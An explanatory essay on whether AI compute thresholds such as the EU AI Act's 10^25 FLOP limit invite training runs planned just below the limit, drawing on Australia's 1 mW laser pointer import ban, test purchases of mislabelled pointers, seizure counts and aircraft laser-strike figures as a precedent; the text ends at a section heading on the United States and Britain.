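# Do compute thresholds for AI invite training runs just below the limit? Australia's 1 mW laser pointer ban as a precedent

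## Power limits, compute limits and the ways people respond to them

A compute threshold in an AI law imposes extra duties on developers who train a model using more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 sets it at 10^26. Developers might respond by planning training runs that end just below the threshold. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the language model developer Cohere, names this kind of gaming as a possible consequence.

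The AI rules are too new to have a long record, but some older limits have one. Since 1 July 2008 Australia has prohibited the import of hand-held laser pointers stronger than 1 milliwatt, and a researcher later bought a batch of pointers and measured them. Laser pointers and training runs costing millions of dollars have little in common as products, but both rules limit a continuous quantity used as a proxy for danger, and the people subject to them decide how to respond.

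### What one milliwatt measures

A milliwatt (mW) is a thousandth of a watt. For a laser pointer, it measures the power emitted as light, which is far less than the power the battery supplies. A laser can be hazardous to the eye at a much lower power than a household lamp because its narrow beam can pass entirely through the pupil, and the eye then focuses it. If a beam fills a pupil 7 mm wide and is focused to a spot 0.08 mm across, the light becomes about 7,700 times more concentrated. Curtin University's safety guidance compares looking into a 1 mW laser to looking at the sun.

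The Australian Government's *Customs (Prohibited Imports) Amendment Regulations 2008 (No. 3)* apply to pointers with "an accessible emission level of greater than 1 mW". Accessible emission is the light that could reach a person, not all the light the laser generates inside its casing. *Laser products*, a section of the online US federal code (eCFR), defines human access as the ability of any part of the body to intercept the radiation. A desktop printer can contain a strong laser and still belong to the safest class because its housing lets no hazardous light out. To measure the level, a tester places a detector behind a round opening 7 mm wide, about the size of a fully open pupil. The US rules also require the tester to set every control for the highest reading, so a pointer with a dimmer switch is measured at its brightest setting.

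One milliwatt is the ceiling of Class 2 in the international system of laser classes. Schulmeister and Jean (2010), in *The risk of retinal injury from Class 2R and visible Class 3R*, give the formula behind it. For a narrow visible beam, the highest permissible power in watts for an exposure of t seconds is

7 × 10^-4 × t^-0.25

With t = 0.25 seconds, the result is 0.99 mW, which the standard rounds to 1 mW. A person supposedly needs that quarter of a second to blink or turn away from a bright light. Safety specialists call this the aversion response, and *Classes of laser* (2020), a safety code from the British research council STFC, treats Class 2 lasers as safe because of it. ARPANSA, Australia's radiation protection agency, gives the public the same explanation.

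The blink story is too simple. Schulmeister and Jean cite experiments in which a large share of people did not blink when a laser hit the eye. They argue that the low power does most of the protecting. Using injury data from rhesus monkeys and a computer model, they found that 1 mW of green light stays about a factor of three below the injury level even after five seconds. Longer exposure lowers the injury level only slowly: going from a hundredth of a second to a full second roughly halves the power needed for a burn. (Prolonged staring at blue or green light can still injure the eye by a chemical route.)

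The risk of eye injury does not jump at 1 mW. For a quarter-second exposure, the permitted level is about a tenth of the measured injury level, and Schulmeister and Jean think the Class 2 limit could be 3 mW if there were no uncertainty about how small a spot the eye forms. The World Health Organization advised in 1998 against selling consumers any pointer above Class 2, while the United States permits 5 mW, five times the Class 2 limit, according to the medical article *Retinal burns from laser pointers*.

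The Australian ban also targeted a different harm. In *High Powered Laser Ban Begins 1 July*, Minister for Home Affairs Bob Debus presented it as a response to people who aimed pointers at commercial aircraft. The danger there is mainly a dazzled pilot, and STFC warns that even a Class 2 beam can dazzle severely. The 1 mW limit, which was based on eye injury at close range, was thus used to address the risk of distraction at long range. Power affects both risks, but neither begins at 1 mW.

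### Counting the arithmetic in a training run

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the text better. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) this takes, where one operation is an addition or multiplication of numbers in the usual computer format.

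Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's operations per second are like the car's speed. An Nvidia A100, a processor common in AI work a few years ago, can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). At that rate, 10^25 operations would take about 1,000 of these chips a year, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at their peak.

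Developers usually estimate the total from the design of the model:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four. The European Commission's guidelines, quoted in Sayssa (2025), *Training compute*, likewise describe compute as typically proportional to parameters times training examples. One of the Commission's examples fits the formula. The model had 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, and used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

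Take a larger model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, which is below a limit of 10^25. Training the same model on 18 trillion tokens takes 1.08 × 10^25, so a fifth more data moves the developer into a different legal category. The model reaches the limit at about 16.7 trillion tokens. A developer who kept to 15 trillion tokens would cross it with about 112 billion parameters instead. Since the developer chooses both figures before the run begins, simple arithmetic is enough to plan a run just under the limit. These estimates cover pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage. Which later stages count towards a limit depends on the rule.

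### Why regulators count compute, and the main doubt

Regulators care about harm, which nobody can measure directly, and Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for counting operations instead. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, so duties such as protecting the model against theft can apply during the run. The count is a single number that takes little work to calculate, and cloud companies that rent out the chips can check it without seeing the developer's data or methods. Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that chip rental costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, which leaves most universities and small firms out of scope.

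A compute threshold is useful only if compute is connected with danger. Heim and Koessler describe the connection as a chain. More compute goes with lower loss, where loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with more risk, because people can misuse a stronger model for worse things and will rely on it more. Each link is a correlation with exceptions, and the errors add up along the chain.

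They also argue that compute is hard to game. A developer might lower a model's score on one test without making the model much weaker, but using less compute with the same methods does make it weaker, and so less risky. This argument holds well for large reductions in compute, but is much weaker for small ones near the threshold. By their figures, the compute in notable training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2023, so a tenth of a run's compute amounts to less than a month of growth. A developer who trims a run from 1.1 × 10^25 to just under 10^25 gives up very little capability and leaves the category.

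The main doubt about compute limits is that compute is only distantly related to harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares limits on compute, capability and estimated risk. Regulators would ideally limit risk, but estimates of it are still unreliable. Capability is easier to evaluate, but it is an imperfect proxy for risk. Compute is "even further removed from risk", but anyone can count it early. The Commission has also called training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

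Cohere argues that compute is an unreliable guide to capability and risk. Better data, refinement after pretraining and new model designs can all raise capability without a matching rise in compute, and risk depends on where people use a model and what safety work went into it. Cohere cites Falcon 180B, which much smaller models such as Llama-3 8B outperform. But those sizes are parameter counts, and training compute also depends on the amount of training data, so the example is weaker evidence about compute than it seems. Cohere is also a developer that such rules might cover, so it has an interest in the outcome.

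Later evidence has strengthened the doubt. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) still favour compute as the best measure available before a model's release, but report that its link with capability has weakened. Developers now also get gains from computation a model does while answering a question, and from training text written by other models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, some of them at the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP.

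### Limits that ban and limits that trigger duties

An Australian importer may not bring in a 2 mW laser pointer without written permission. A developer who trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP may still sell it in Europe, but has to notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure. The first compute threshold, set by a 2023 US executive order that President Trump later revoked, similarly required companies to report to the government if they went above 10^26 operations.

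Researchers who support compute thresholds mostly want them to identify models that need a closer look. Heim and Koessler argue that a measure as crude as compute should carry only modest consequences, and that a model's safeguards should depend on tests of its capabilities. Koessler and colleagues reject using compute to decide whether a company may go ahead with a risky activity. Pistillo and colleagues call the threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

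A seller who obeys a ban loses all sales of stronger pointers, whereas a developer who crosses a trigger only takes on extra duties. The developer will stay below the trigger if those duties would cost more than the extra compute is worth. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, a company that had planned to use 1.1 × 10^25 would give up little by staying below it, but one that had planned 5 × 10^25 would give up four fifths of its run, and few duties cost that much. If a trigger leads anyone to hold back, it should be developers who had planned runs slightly above the limit.

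People have an incentive to lie when the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Banning a popular product strengthens that incentive by increasing the gain, as does weak inspection, which makes getting caught less likely.

### Four responses to a limit

"Gaming the threshold" can mean several things that need different remedies. Suppose an airline allows 7 kg of cabin baggage and asks passengers to weigh their own bags.

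- **Staying under** means really reducing the regulated quantity to just below the limit. The passenger takes out a pair of shoes and the scale shows 6.9 kg. The developer in the example above would stop at 16.5 trillion tokens instead of 18.
- **False declaration** means exceeding the limit while stating a figure below it. The passenger writes 7 kg on the tag of a 10 kg bag. Australian pointers belong here, since the sellers had advertised the test purchases as under 1 mW and nearly all of them exceeded it.
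- **Displacement** means getting the same result through something the rule does not count. The passenger moves the heavy books into the pockets of a coat. A developer might spend less on training and let the model compute for longer each time it answers.
- **Incidental compliance** means being below the limit for reasons unrelated to the rule. The passenger is away for one night and owns a light bag. Heim and Koessler put the gradual improvement of training methods in this category when they call it natural progress, as opposed to active circumvention.

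Separating them takes at least two figures for each case, the true one and the stated one, and usually something to compare them with.

| Response | True figure | Stated figure | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying under | Just below the limit | Accurate | Cases pile up below the limit and thin out above it once the rule begins |
| False declaration | Above | Below | An independent measurement contradicts the statement |
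| Displacement | Below, or outside the rule | Accurate | The regulated quantity falls while the result it was meant to limit continues |
| Incidental compliance | Below, often by a wide margin | Accurate | The same figures occur before the rule, or where no rule applies |

Stated figures alone can be very misleading. Physics Today's *Australian laser pointer ban appears ineffective* (2014) describes an order of 44 pointers, all advertised as under the limit, so a survey of the advertisements would have found full compliance. A power meter can check a pointer's output, but no equally simple test exists for a training run. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing two separate estimates of the compute used, one based on the chips and hours and the other on the model's size and data. If the two differ widely, the developer should explain why. They also suggest protecting whistleblowers and monitoring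 large computing clusters, which could reveal runs that a developer never declared.

Staying under and incidental compliance are the hardest pair to tell apart, because in both cases the developer is below the limit and reports this truthfully. A single model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could be an example of either. With many models, researchers can test statistically for clustering, meaning an excess of models just below the limit and a shortage just above it. For a single model, the best evidence would be a document showing that the developer had planned a larger run and shrank it because of the rule.

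## What Australia banned and what sellers then shipped

For the Australian laser pointers, we have both the power that sellers advertised and the power measured later. The equivalent figures are hard to get for an AI training run. The sellers were responding to a rule that began as a weapons law in a single state.

### A weapons rule borrowed from Victoria

Victoria classed laser pointers above 1 mW as prohibited weapons, along with flick knives and knuckledusters, before there was any national rule. In September 2007 the state's premier, John Brumby, wrote to the Prime Minister about controlling imports. According to the Australian Customs and Border Protection Service's *Post Implementation Review* (2012), pointing a laser at an aircraft was already a specific federal offence, with up to two years in prison, but people kept doing it. In March 2008 there was a series of coordinated attacks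 with green lasers at Sydney's main airport. Customs chaired a committee of government departments to look for a response. The minister, Bob Debus, announced a ban on 6 April, and the import control took effect on 1 July.

The ban came less than four months after the attacks. Customs cited the urgency as its reason for skipping a formal public consultation and a regulatory impact statement, which is a study of a rule's likely effects before it begins. When Debus announced the ban, the government had not yet decided which classes of pointer it would cover. It later adopted Victoria's definition almost word for word, so the national limit of 1 mW comes from Victoria. This made practical sense because Customs intended the import control to support state laws on possession, and a higher import limit would have let in pointers that Victorians could not legally own.

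Importers with a good reason, such as surveyors and astronomers, could still get a permit. Applicants needed permission from the state police to possess the pointer before applying to Customs, which charged nothing and took about three weeks. The Astronomical Society of Australia considered anything above 20 mW excessive for astronomy, and Customs refused astronomers stronger pointers unless they had scientific evidence to the contrary. In March 2012, South Australia and the Australian Capital Territory had the same 1 mW limit on possession as Victoria, while Queensland and Tasmania had only draft legislation.

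A pointer's legality depends on the light it emits. A 30 mW pointer labelled 1 mW is still illegal, so the false label helps the seller only as long as nobody measures the beam. Customs bought 17 testing devices for its regional offices, at A$750 each, and made a training film on how to use them. In South Australia, the authorities had to test the beam to prove an offence. Ordinary buyers have no meter and must rely on the seller's figure.

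### Forty-four pointers from one search

Trevor Wheatley, an engineer at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, chairs the national standards committee on laser safety. In mid-2012 he bought a violet pointer that an Australian eBay seller had advertised as 1 mW, measured it and found that it was far stronger. To find out whether this was a one-off, he imitated an ordinary shopper who knows about the 1 mW limit (Wheatley 2013, *Laser Pointer Prohibition*). He typed "laser pointer 1mW" into Google, followed the first unpaid result to eBay's Australian site and ran the same search there, which returned 105 listings. He kept only fixed-price offers and dropped duplicates from the same seller, which left 44 pointers. He ordered all of them: 20 red, 18 green and six violet. Seventeen came from sellers in Australia, 13 from Hong Kong, 11 from China, two from Britain and one from the United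 States.

Forty pointers arrived without incident and one never came. Customs intercepted the other three, measured them, kept the two that exceeded 1 mW and released the third. Wheatley therefore had results for 43 pointers, 41 he measured himself and two measured by Customs. He took five readings with each of two power meters. Green pointers can also emit invisible infrared light, so he used filters to measure their infrared output separately and compared the combined visible and infrared power with the advertised power.

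Of the 43 pointers, 41 exceeded 1 mW. (ARPANSA, the radiation protection agency, gives the result as 42 out of 44, apparently counting the pointer that never arrived as illegal.) The strongest was a red pointer at 112 ± 8 mW, and 23 of the 43 were more than five times over the limit. Colour made a large difference. In *Lasers*, a set of slides from the national science agency CSIRO, Webster (2015) reports that 86% of Wheatley's green and violet pointers exceeded 5 mW, which means only about three red ones did. Many of the red lasers were extras built into wireless keyboards, presentation remotes and torches, mostly with small button batteries. These were weaker, but all still exceeded 1 mW. The worst group was a common type of slim black and silver pointer that runs on two AAA batteries, of which 78% were between five and more than 100 times over the limit.

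The pointers were falsely declared rather than built to stay under the limit. If manufacturers had lowered the power to fit the Australian rule, Wheatley should have measured many pointers at 0.8 or 0.9 mW, but only two of the 43 were below 1 mW.

All the listings had promised 1 mW or less, but only 40% of the pointers arrived with a label of 1 mW or less. Another 28% had a label of 5 mW or less, 30% had no label, and one had a label of up to 10 mW. Among the pointers from Australian sellers, 88% (14 or 15 pointers) had a 1 mW label. Overseas sellers supplied more than half of the sample but only two or three of the roughly 17 pointers with that label. Wheatley interprets this to mean that the overseas sellers were labelling for a 5 mW limit, like the American one, and advertising for the Australian one.

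Wheatley takes the packaging as further evidence that sellers acted knowingly, since only one of the 43 parcels was clearly marked as a laser pointer. This is a reasonable inference for parcels from abroad, and American officials had the same suspicion. *New Zealand* (2019), a LaserPointerSafety.com page of news about laser imports, describes a 2013 request from the US Food and Drug Administration for help with lasers that it believed were entering the country in packages marked "flashlight" or "toy". The inference is weaker for the Australian sellers, because parcels posted inside Australia don't go through customs and plenty of honest shops use plain envelopes.

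Most of the pointers cost less than A$20. Two cost much more, and one of those was the poorest in the sample. The other, at over A$70, was the only pointer that performed as its seller claimed and met the safety standards. From Wheatley's scattered remarks, it seems that this pointer came from the American supplier, whose sale eBay had blocked, so Wheatley had to order it from the supplier's own website. It also seems to have been in the one parcel openly marked as a laser pointer, which Customs stopped. This is only one parcel, but it illustrates how checks that rely on descriptions can catch honest sellers.

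### Later measurements in Australia

Two smaller sets of measurements agree with Wheatley's. In a June 2015 talk, Webster showed a forum of radiation licence holders three pointers from a Sydney supplier, each labelled under 1 mW. The red one measured 27 mW, the green one 67 mW and the violet one 100 mW. The supplier was still advertising at the time. Three pointers from one shop are weak evidence about the market, but they confirm that a domestic seller, within easy reach of the police, could keep selling overpowered pointers under a false label.

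Researchers at RMIT University in Melbourne then bought eight laser pointers from electronics shops and websites for less than A$30 each. They published the results in *Green lasers are beyond power limits mandated by safety standards* (Lee, Fox and colleagues, 2016). All four green pointers were far over the 1 mW limit, at 51 to 127 mW. Three of the four red ones were legal, according to Medical Xpress' *Over-the-counter laser pointers a threat to eyesight* (2016). LaserPointerSafety.com's *Australia* (2016) adds that the fourth red pointer measured about 8.5 mW and that the 127 mW green one was labelled Class 2, which means at most 1 mW. The researchers did not separate visible light from infrared, so some of the green pointers' excess power was probably invisible.

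The three legal red pointers are the nearest example in the Australian tests of sellers keeping within the limit. It is unknown whether the limit had anything to do with their low power. Their compliance may have been incidental, because a red pointer gets its light straight from a diode that burns out if the current is too high, so a weak diode makes a weak pointer under any law.

ARPANSA has continued to warn about false labels. In October 2022 it announced a joint campaign with eBay, which said that it used filters to block listings for pointers above 1 mW. Such filters presumably rely on what the seller types, so they would block an honest listing for a 20 mW pointer but let through a 67 mW pointer advertised as 1 mW. Nearly everything Wheatley bought through eBay was misdescribed in this way. eBay's Australian site has also told users that a "1mW" pointer is stronger than its label if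 it is advertised as able to point at something more than 30 metres away. In an undated warning to the freight industry, ARPANSA blames both unreliable specifications and deliberate misrepresentation for pointers that reach consumers at more than 100 times the limit. The statistics in both ARPANSA announcements come from Wheatley's 2012 purchases, and there seems to be no newer Australian sample of similar size.

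### Whether the ban caused the false labels

Wheatley ends by suggesting that the ban may have made pointers more dangerous without making them much harder to get. He reasons that a strong laser is more dangerous when it is labelled as safe, because someone who buys a pointer marked 50 mW at least knows to keep it away from children. He offers this as a hypothesis and says the ban has probably deterred some buyers. MIT Technology Review was less careful. Its article *The Worrying Failure Of Australia's Ban On High-Power Laser Pointers* presented the study as an answer to whether the ban had worked, and concluded that such legislation was probably the wrong approach.

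The study cannot show that the ban led sellers to ship pointers stronger than their labels, because Wheatley had no measurements of pointers sold in Australia before July 2008. The Customs review has none either. Nine in ten cheap pointers may already have been stronger than their labels in 2007.

The search term also biased the sample. Wheatley searched for "laser pointer 1mW", so he would have found mostly sellers claiming 1 mW in any country. This weakens his argument that it cannot be a coincidence that every seller on the Australian site claimed 1 mW or less. The search also left out anyone who openly offered a 20 mW pointer to astronomers with permits, and it could not count sellers who had left the market because of the ban. The result is a fair estimate of how often a cheap "1 mW" pointer on eBay really was one, but a poor guide to how the ban affected the market as a whole.

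A successful ban could even look like a failure if sellers leave the market. The Czech Trade Inspection Authority's *Fewer problematic laser pointers in the market* (2015) found pointers on sale at only 35 of the 118 places it monitored, because most sellers had cut back or stopped selling them, but it still found faults in 31 cases. When careful shops stop selling a product, careless shops make up more of the remaining trade, so test purchases will show a low rate of compliance even though the trade is much smaller.

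New Zealand is the closest parallel. Its 1 mW limit began in March 2014 and was in line with Australia's, according to Scoop's *New controls on dangerous laser pointers*. The New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Implementation of Regulatory Controls on High-power Laser Pointers* (2021) reports an immediate fall in the availability of strong pointers on local auction sites and in shops. The ministry also tested 22 pointers that it suspected of being too strong. Scoop's *Successful first three months of laser controls* (2014) reports that 17 were over the limit and eight had no label, though a sample of suspicious pointers can't be used to estimate the rate for the whole market. Five years on, the ministry still complained that sellers were advertising pointers far stronger than their labels stated. In Australia, too, open local sales may have fallen quickly while false labels persisted, without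 anyone recording the fall.

### Pointers sold under other limits

Without a baseline, the best evidence comes from countries with a different limit, such as the United States, which allows 5 mW. Hadler, Tobares and Dowell tested 122 pointers for the US standards institute NIST. *Random testing reveals excessive power in commercial laser pointers* (2013) reports that 89.7% of the green ones and 44.4% of the red ones broke the federal limits, which cover infrared as well as visible light. All the pointers had labels for a class that goes up to 5 mW, according to Optics.org's *NIST* (2013). About half emitted at least twice the permitted power at some wavelength, and the strongest reached 66.5 mW.

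European results are similar. Webster's slides summarise several tests. In one, by PROSAFE, a network of European product safety authorities, all the green and violet pointers and 59% of the red ones failed. The UK's Health Protection Agency measured 219 pointers and found 96% above 1 mW, but its samples came from a single importer whom the authorities already suspected, so they may be worse than average. The importer sold an estimated 35,000 pointers for more than £1 million between 2009 and 2011. The man who pleaded guilty received a suspended jail term and 300 hours of community service.

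The failure rates are not directly comparable because a 3 mW pointer is illegal in Australia and legal in the United States. Counting the pointers above 5 mW makes most of the samples comparable.

| Sample | Pointers measured | Above 1 mW | Above 5 mW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, eBay purchases of 2012 | 43 | 41 | 23 |
| Australia, RMIT | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| UK, Health Protection Agency, one importer | 219 | 96% | 80% |
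| UK, tests by Lucidos | 20 | at least 16 | 16 |
| Amazon.com, labelled under 5 mW | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| US, NIST | 122 | not given | 90% of green and 44% of red, counting excess infrared |

By this measure, the pointers sold in Australia were no stronger than those sold elsewhere. Wheatley's sample looks slightly better than most, but it includes keyboards and torches, and the ranking means little across samples this different. Eighteen of his pointers were above 1 mW but no more than 5 mW, so their power would probably have been legal in the United States. Australia's stricter limit made them illegal without any change to the product.

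None of these countries is a clean control, because they all had a limit. An American seller has the same reason to print 5 mW on a 60 mW pointer as an Australian seller has to print 1 mW. The comparison shows that false labels also occur under higher limits than Australia's, but not whether limits in general encourage them. Switzerland comes closest to a market without a ban. In September 2011, LaserPointerSafety.com reported in *Switzerland* (2011) that the country's metrology office had found 95% of the pointers it tested to be stronger than their labels. Switzerland had banned the sale of powerful pointers only that May, so many of those pointers may well have been made before the ban.

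Purchases since 2020, all from outside Australia, look much the same. In *Retinal injuries in seven teenage boys from the same handheld laser*, doctors in Oslo describe a green laser that the boys had been playing with in January 2020. It had been bought online and was labelled under 5 mW, but it measured 80 to 90 mW. In October 2023 OPSS's *Product Safety Report*, from the UK's product safety office, warned of overpowered pointers on Amazon with incorrect labels. One green pointer measured 24 mW, according to OPSS's *High Powered Laser Pointer*, and another, with no safety label, measured 93 mW. Labels can also overstate power, and sellers seem to do this where buyers want powerful lasers. *Illegal laser pointers on Amazon.com* mentions a blue laser from 2022 labelled 50,000 mW, which is impossible for a hand-held device.

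### Why cheap pointers are too strong

The design of green pointers explains much of the excess. *A Green Laser Pointer Hazard* (Galang, Restelli and colleagues, 2010) describes how they produce light in three steps. A diode emits infrared light at 808 nanometres. A crystal containing neodymium absorbs this light and emits infrared at 1,064 nanometres. A second crystal then halves the wavelength to 532 nanometres, which is green. Any infrared that the crystals fail to convert leaves the pointer with the green beam unless a filter blocks it. The eye does not blink in response to this infrared because it cannot see it.

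Galang and colleagues had bought three green pointers in the United States for US$15 each. The sellers openly advertised them as 10 mW, twice the American limit. One looked much dimmer than the others. It emitted 20 mW in total, but with about ten times as much infrared as green, so the visible beam was only about 2 mW. The researchers took it apart, found no infrared filter or holder for one, and concluded that the manufacturer had designed it that way. NIST says that an inexpensive filter could cut the infrared by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The RMIT team also thought that manufacturers were leaving filters out to save money.

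A pointer's output also varies with conditions. *Public unwittingly buying dangerous laser pointers, warn scientists* (Melvin, 2017) reports that University of Bath researchers found some pointers that seem safe at room temperature but become much stronger outdoors or as they warm up in use. In *Multimodal imaging documentation of rapid evolution of retinal changes*, doctors measured a red pointer labelled under 5 mW at 85 to 90 mW with its old batteries and 102.5 to 105 mW with new ones. A manufacturer could therefore test a pointer honestly and still sell one that sometimes breaks the limit, but a change of batteries doesn't explain how far this one exceeded its label.

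Infrared leakage cannot account for it either, because the strongest pointer in Wheatley's sample was red, and red pointers do not make their light from infrared. It is likelier that nobody checks the pointers' power. Wheatley concluded that the sellers made little or no effort to test their products against any safety standard. A company selling tens of thousands of pointers could afford NIST's test rig, which cost about US$2,000 in parts, but a seller of A$10 pointers gains nothing from learning that the stock is illegal.

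Careless manufacturing explains why the pointers were strong, but not why Australian sellers labelled them 1 mW when overseas sellers labelled similar pointers 5 mW or gave no figure. The ban probably contributed to that difference. The labels are better evidence of its effect than the advertisements Wheatley relied on, because his search term determined which listings he found but not what the pointers' labels said. An Australian seller who labelled a 30 mW pointer accurately would have been advertising a prohibited weapon in most states. The overseas sellers had less to fear and changed only the listing. On this reading, the ban changed the power that sellers stated and left the actual power much the same, although only a similar set of purchases from before 2008 could show how many of the false labels were new.

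## Seizures and laser strikes after the ban

Even if sellers mostly changed how they described their pointers, the ban could still have done some good. Customs might have seized enough strong pointers to make them scarce, or fewer people might have aimed pointers at aircraft. The Australian government published figures on both seizures and laser strikes.

### What Customs seized

From July 2008 to June 2009, the first year of the ban, Customs detected 12,457 pointers above 1 mW. The Australian Customs and Border Protection Service reports 22,051 for the second year and 36,544 for the third, for a total of 71,052 over three years. There is no figure for the year before the ban, when importing the pointers was legal.

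The number of seizures depends on how many prohibited pointers people send and what share of them officers find, so the seizure figures fit equally well with steady or growing imports. If 750,000 pointers had arrived every year, Customs would have caught 1.7% of them in the first year and 4.9% in the third. If officers had always caught 5%, imports would have grown from about 250,000 to about 730,000 a year.

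Both probably happened to some extent. Officers had new testing devices and presumably got better at spotting pointers with practice. Strong pointers were also becoming cheaper. The New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Regulatory Impact Statement*, which argued for a similar ban in 2013, says that New Zealanders could buy only pointers of up to 5 mW until a few years earlier. By 2013 much stronger ones cost around NZ$50.

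Customs at first detected most pointers in the post, but by 2012 it was finding more at airports than anywhere else. Its review doesn't record whether travellers were carrying more of them or officers were searching more bags. Large parcels can also distort the count. The review's cost table lists 3,220 consignments next to the first year's 12,457 pointers, or about four pointers per consignment. In New Zealand, where the numbers are much smaller, one shipment of 600 accounted for most of the 699 pointers seized in 2015–16, and the total fell to 51 the next year.

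### How many pointers got through

Wheatley, who had bought 44 supposedly legal pointers and found nearly all of them over the limit, used his purchases to estimate how many pointers Customs was missing. He suggested that as many as half a million prohibited pointers might have entered Australia in a year. He doesn't show the calculation, but he seems to have divided the 36,544 detections by the share of his own pointers that Customs intercepted, which was three out of 43:

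36,544 × 43 / 3 ≈ 524,000

One of those three was legal, so the better rate is two seizures out of the 41 pointers that were over the limit:

36,544 × 41 / 2 ≈ 749,000

That implies about 750,000 prohibited pointers were sent to Australia in a year, of which about 710,000 got through. The estimate is very uncertain because it relies on only two seizures. If Customs had seized three of Wheatley's 41 pointers, the estimate would be 500,000, and if it had seized one, 1.5 million. A standard 95% confidence interval for the seizure rate is 0.6% to 16.5%, which implies between about 0.2 million and 6 million pointers. The top of that range is hard to believe, since Australia had fewer than 23 million people and 6 million would be more than one new pointer for every four of them.

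Another reason the 750,000 estimate is probably too high is that 17 of Wheatley's 44 orders went to sellers in Australia, whose parcels Customs had no chance to intercept. Of the 27 orders from abroad, between 24 and 26 produced a pointer over the limit, depending on where the missing parcel and the second legal pointer came from. Two seizures out of about 25 is a rate of 8%, which lowers the estimate to roughly 450,000, close to Wheatley's original figure. The range is still very wide, from about 100,000 to 4 million.

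All these versions also assume that the rate for single eBay parcels in mid-2012 holds for everything Customs detected in 2010–11, including pointers in suitcases, and there is no particular reason why it should. The estimates are still useful for showing that Customs missed most pointers ordered online. Even at the favourable end of the range for orders from abroad, about three quarters got through.

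The ban could have reduced supply despite the low catch rate, because some people will have decided not to order a pointer and some sellers will have stopped selling them. Nobody knows how many pointers would have arrived without the ban. When Customs surveyed the main commercial importers, a number of them said they could still stock their previous range by applying for permits.

### Laser strikes on aircraft

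The obvious test of the ban is how often people aimed lasers at aircraft. The transport department's aviation security section counted 648 reported incidents in the year before the ban and 370 in the first year of the ban, a fall of 43%. The count then rose to 596 in the second year and 828 in the third, more than double the first-year figure.

The fall came too soon for scarcer pointers to explain it. An import ban leaves people with the pointers they already own, and Customs had expected no effect on those. If the ban worked by cutting off new supplies, incidents should have fallen slowly at first and then further each year as old pointers broke or got lost. The figures show the opposite pattern. Publicity and new state laws on possession could work faster. Some of the fall may also be chance, because the government acted after an unusually bad spell, and such spells tend to end even without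 intervention.

A spokesman for the transport department said there were 733 reports of laser strikes in the calendar year 2011 and 370 in the first half of 2012, according to *Australia*, LaserPointerSafety.com's collection of news from the country. The website's *Laser/aircraft illumination statistics* gives 502 for 2015, 544 for 2016 and 541 for 2017. Its 2015 data came from Airservices Australia, the state-owned company that runs air traffic control.

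This change of source makes it hard to compare the later years with the period before the ban. *Australia* describes the Airservices figures as rising from 2007 to 2012 and then falling until 2015, and doesn't mention the sharp dip that the department recorded after the ban. In March 2008 a spokesman for the aviation safety regulator told the *Sydney Morning Herald* that the agency was getting five or six reports a week. That rate is equivalent to about 260 to 310 a year, less than half of the department's 648. The 541 incidents in 2017 are therefore well above the regulator's figure from before the ban but 17% below the department's. LaserPointerSafety.com says the rate was still higher than when the ban began, which is true for some of these starting points but not for the department's.

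All of these counts also depend on pilots' willingness to report. American reports rose from about 4,000 in 2014 to over 7,000 in 2015, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) attributed about half of the increase to more lasers and the other half to pilots' greater awareness that they should report strikes. Since about 2017, some American pilots are said to report only the more serious incidents, which would lower the counts. A ban that gets a lot of press coverage probably raises reporting too, and Wheatley worried that the coverage had given some people the idea of pointing lasers at aircraft.

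The reports also can't show how strong the laser was, because a pilot sees a bright light and perhaps its colour, and the police rarely recover the pointer. A fall in strikes from 50 mW pointers could therefore go unnoticed if people used weaker ones more often, although weaker beams dazzle over shorter distances.

Serious consequences are much rarer than strikes. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau received 1,316 reports of laser strikes on large transport aircraft from 2010 to 2014, according to a bureau study reported by FlightGlobal. Eleven of those strikes, or 0.8%, incapacitated a pilot. According to LaserPointerSafety.com, no laser was known to have caused an aircraft accident anywhere as of January 2024. Crashes are the main danger, but they are too rare to measure, so the number of strikes serves as a proxy.

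The 541 strikes in 2017 seem to be the latest published national figure for Australia. More recent information is fragmentary. Australian Aviation's *LifeFlight sounds alarm about laser strikes on helicopters* (2026) reports four strikes on one medical operator's helicopters in 2026 by mid-September, compared with two in all of 2025. Australian Border Force's *ABF reminder to Christmas shoppers about imports* (2022) includes laser pointers among the thousands of prohibited goods that officers seize every year, but gives no number for them.

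### The United States and Britain

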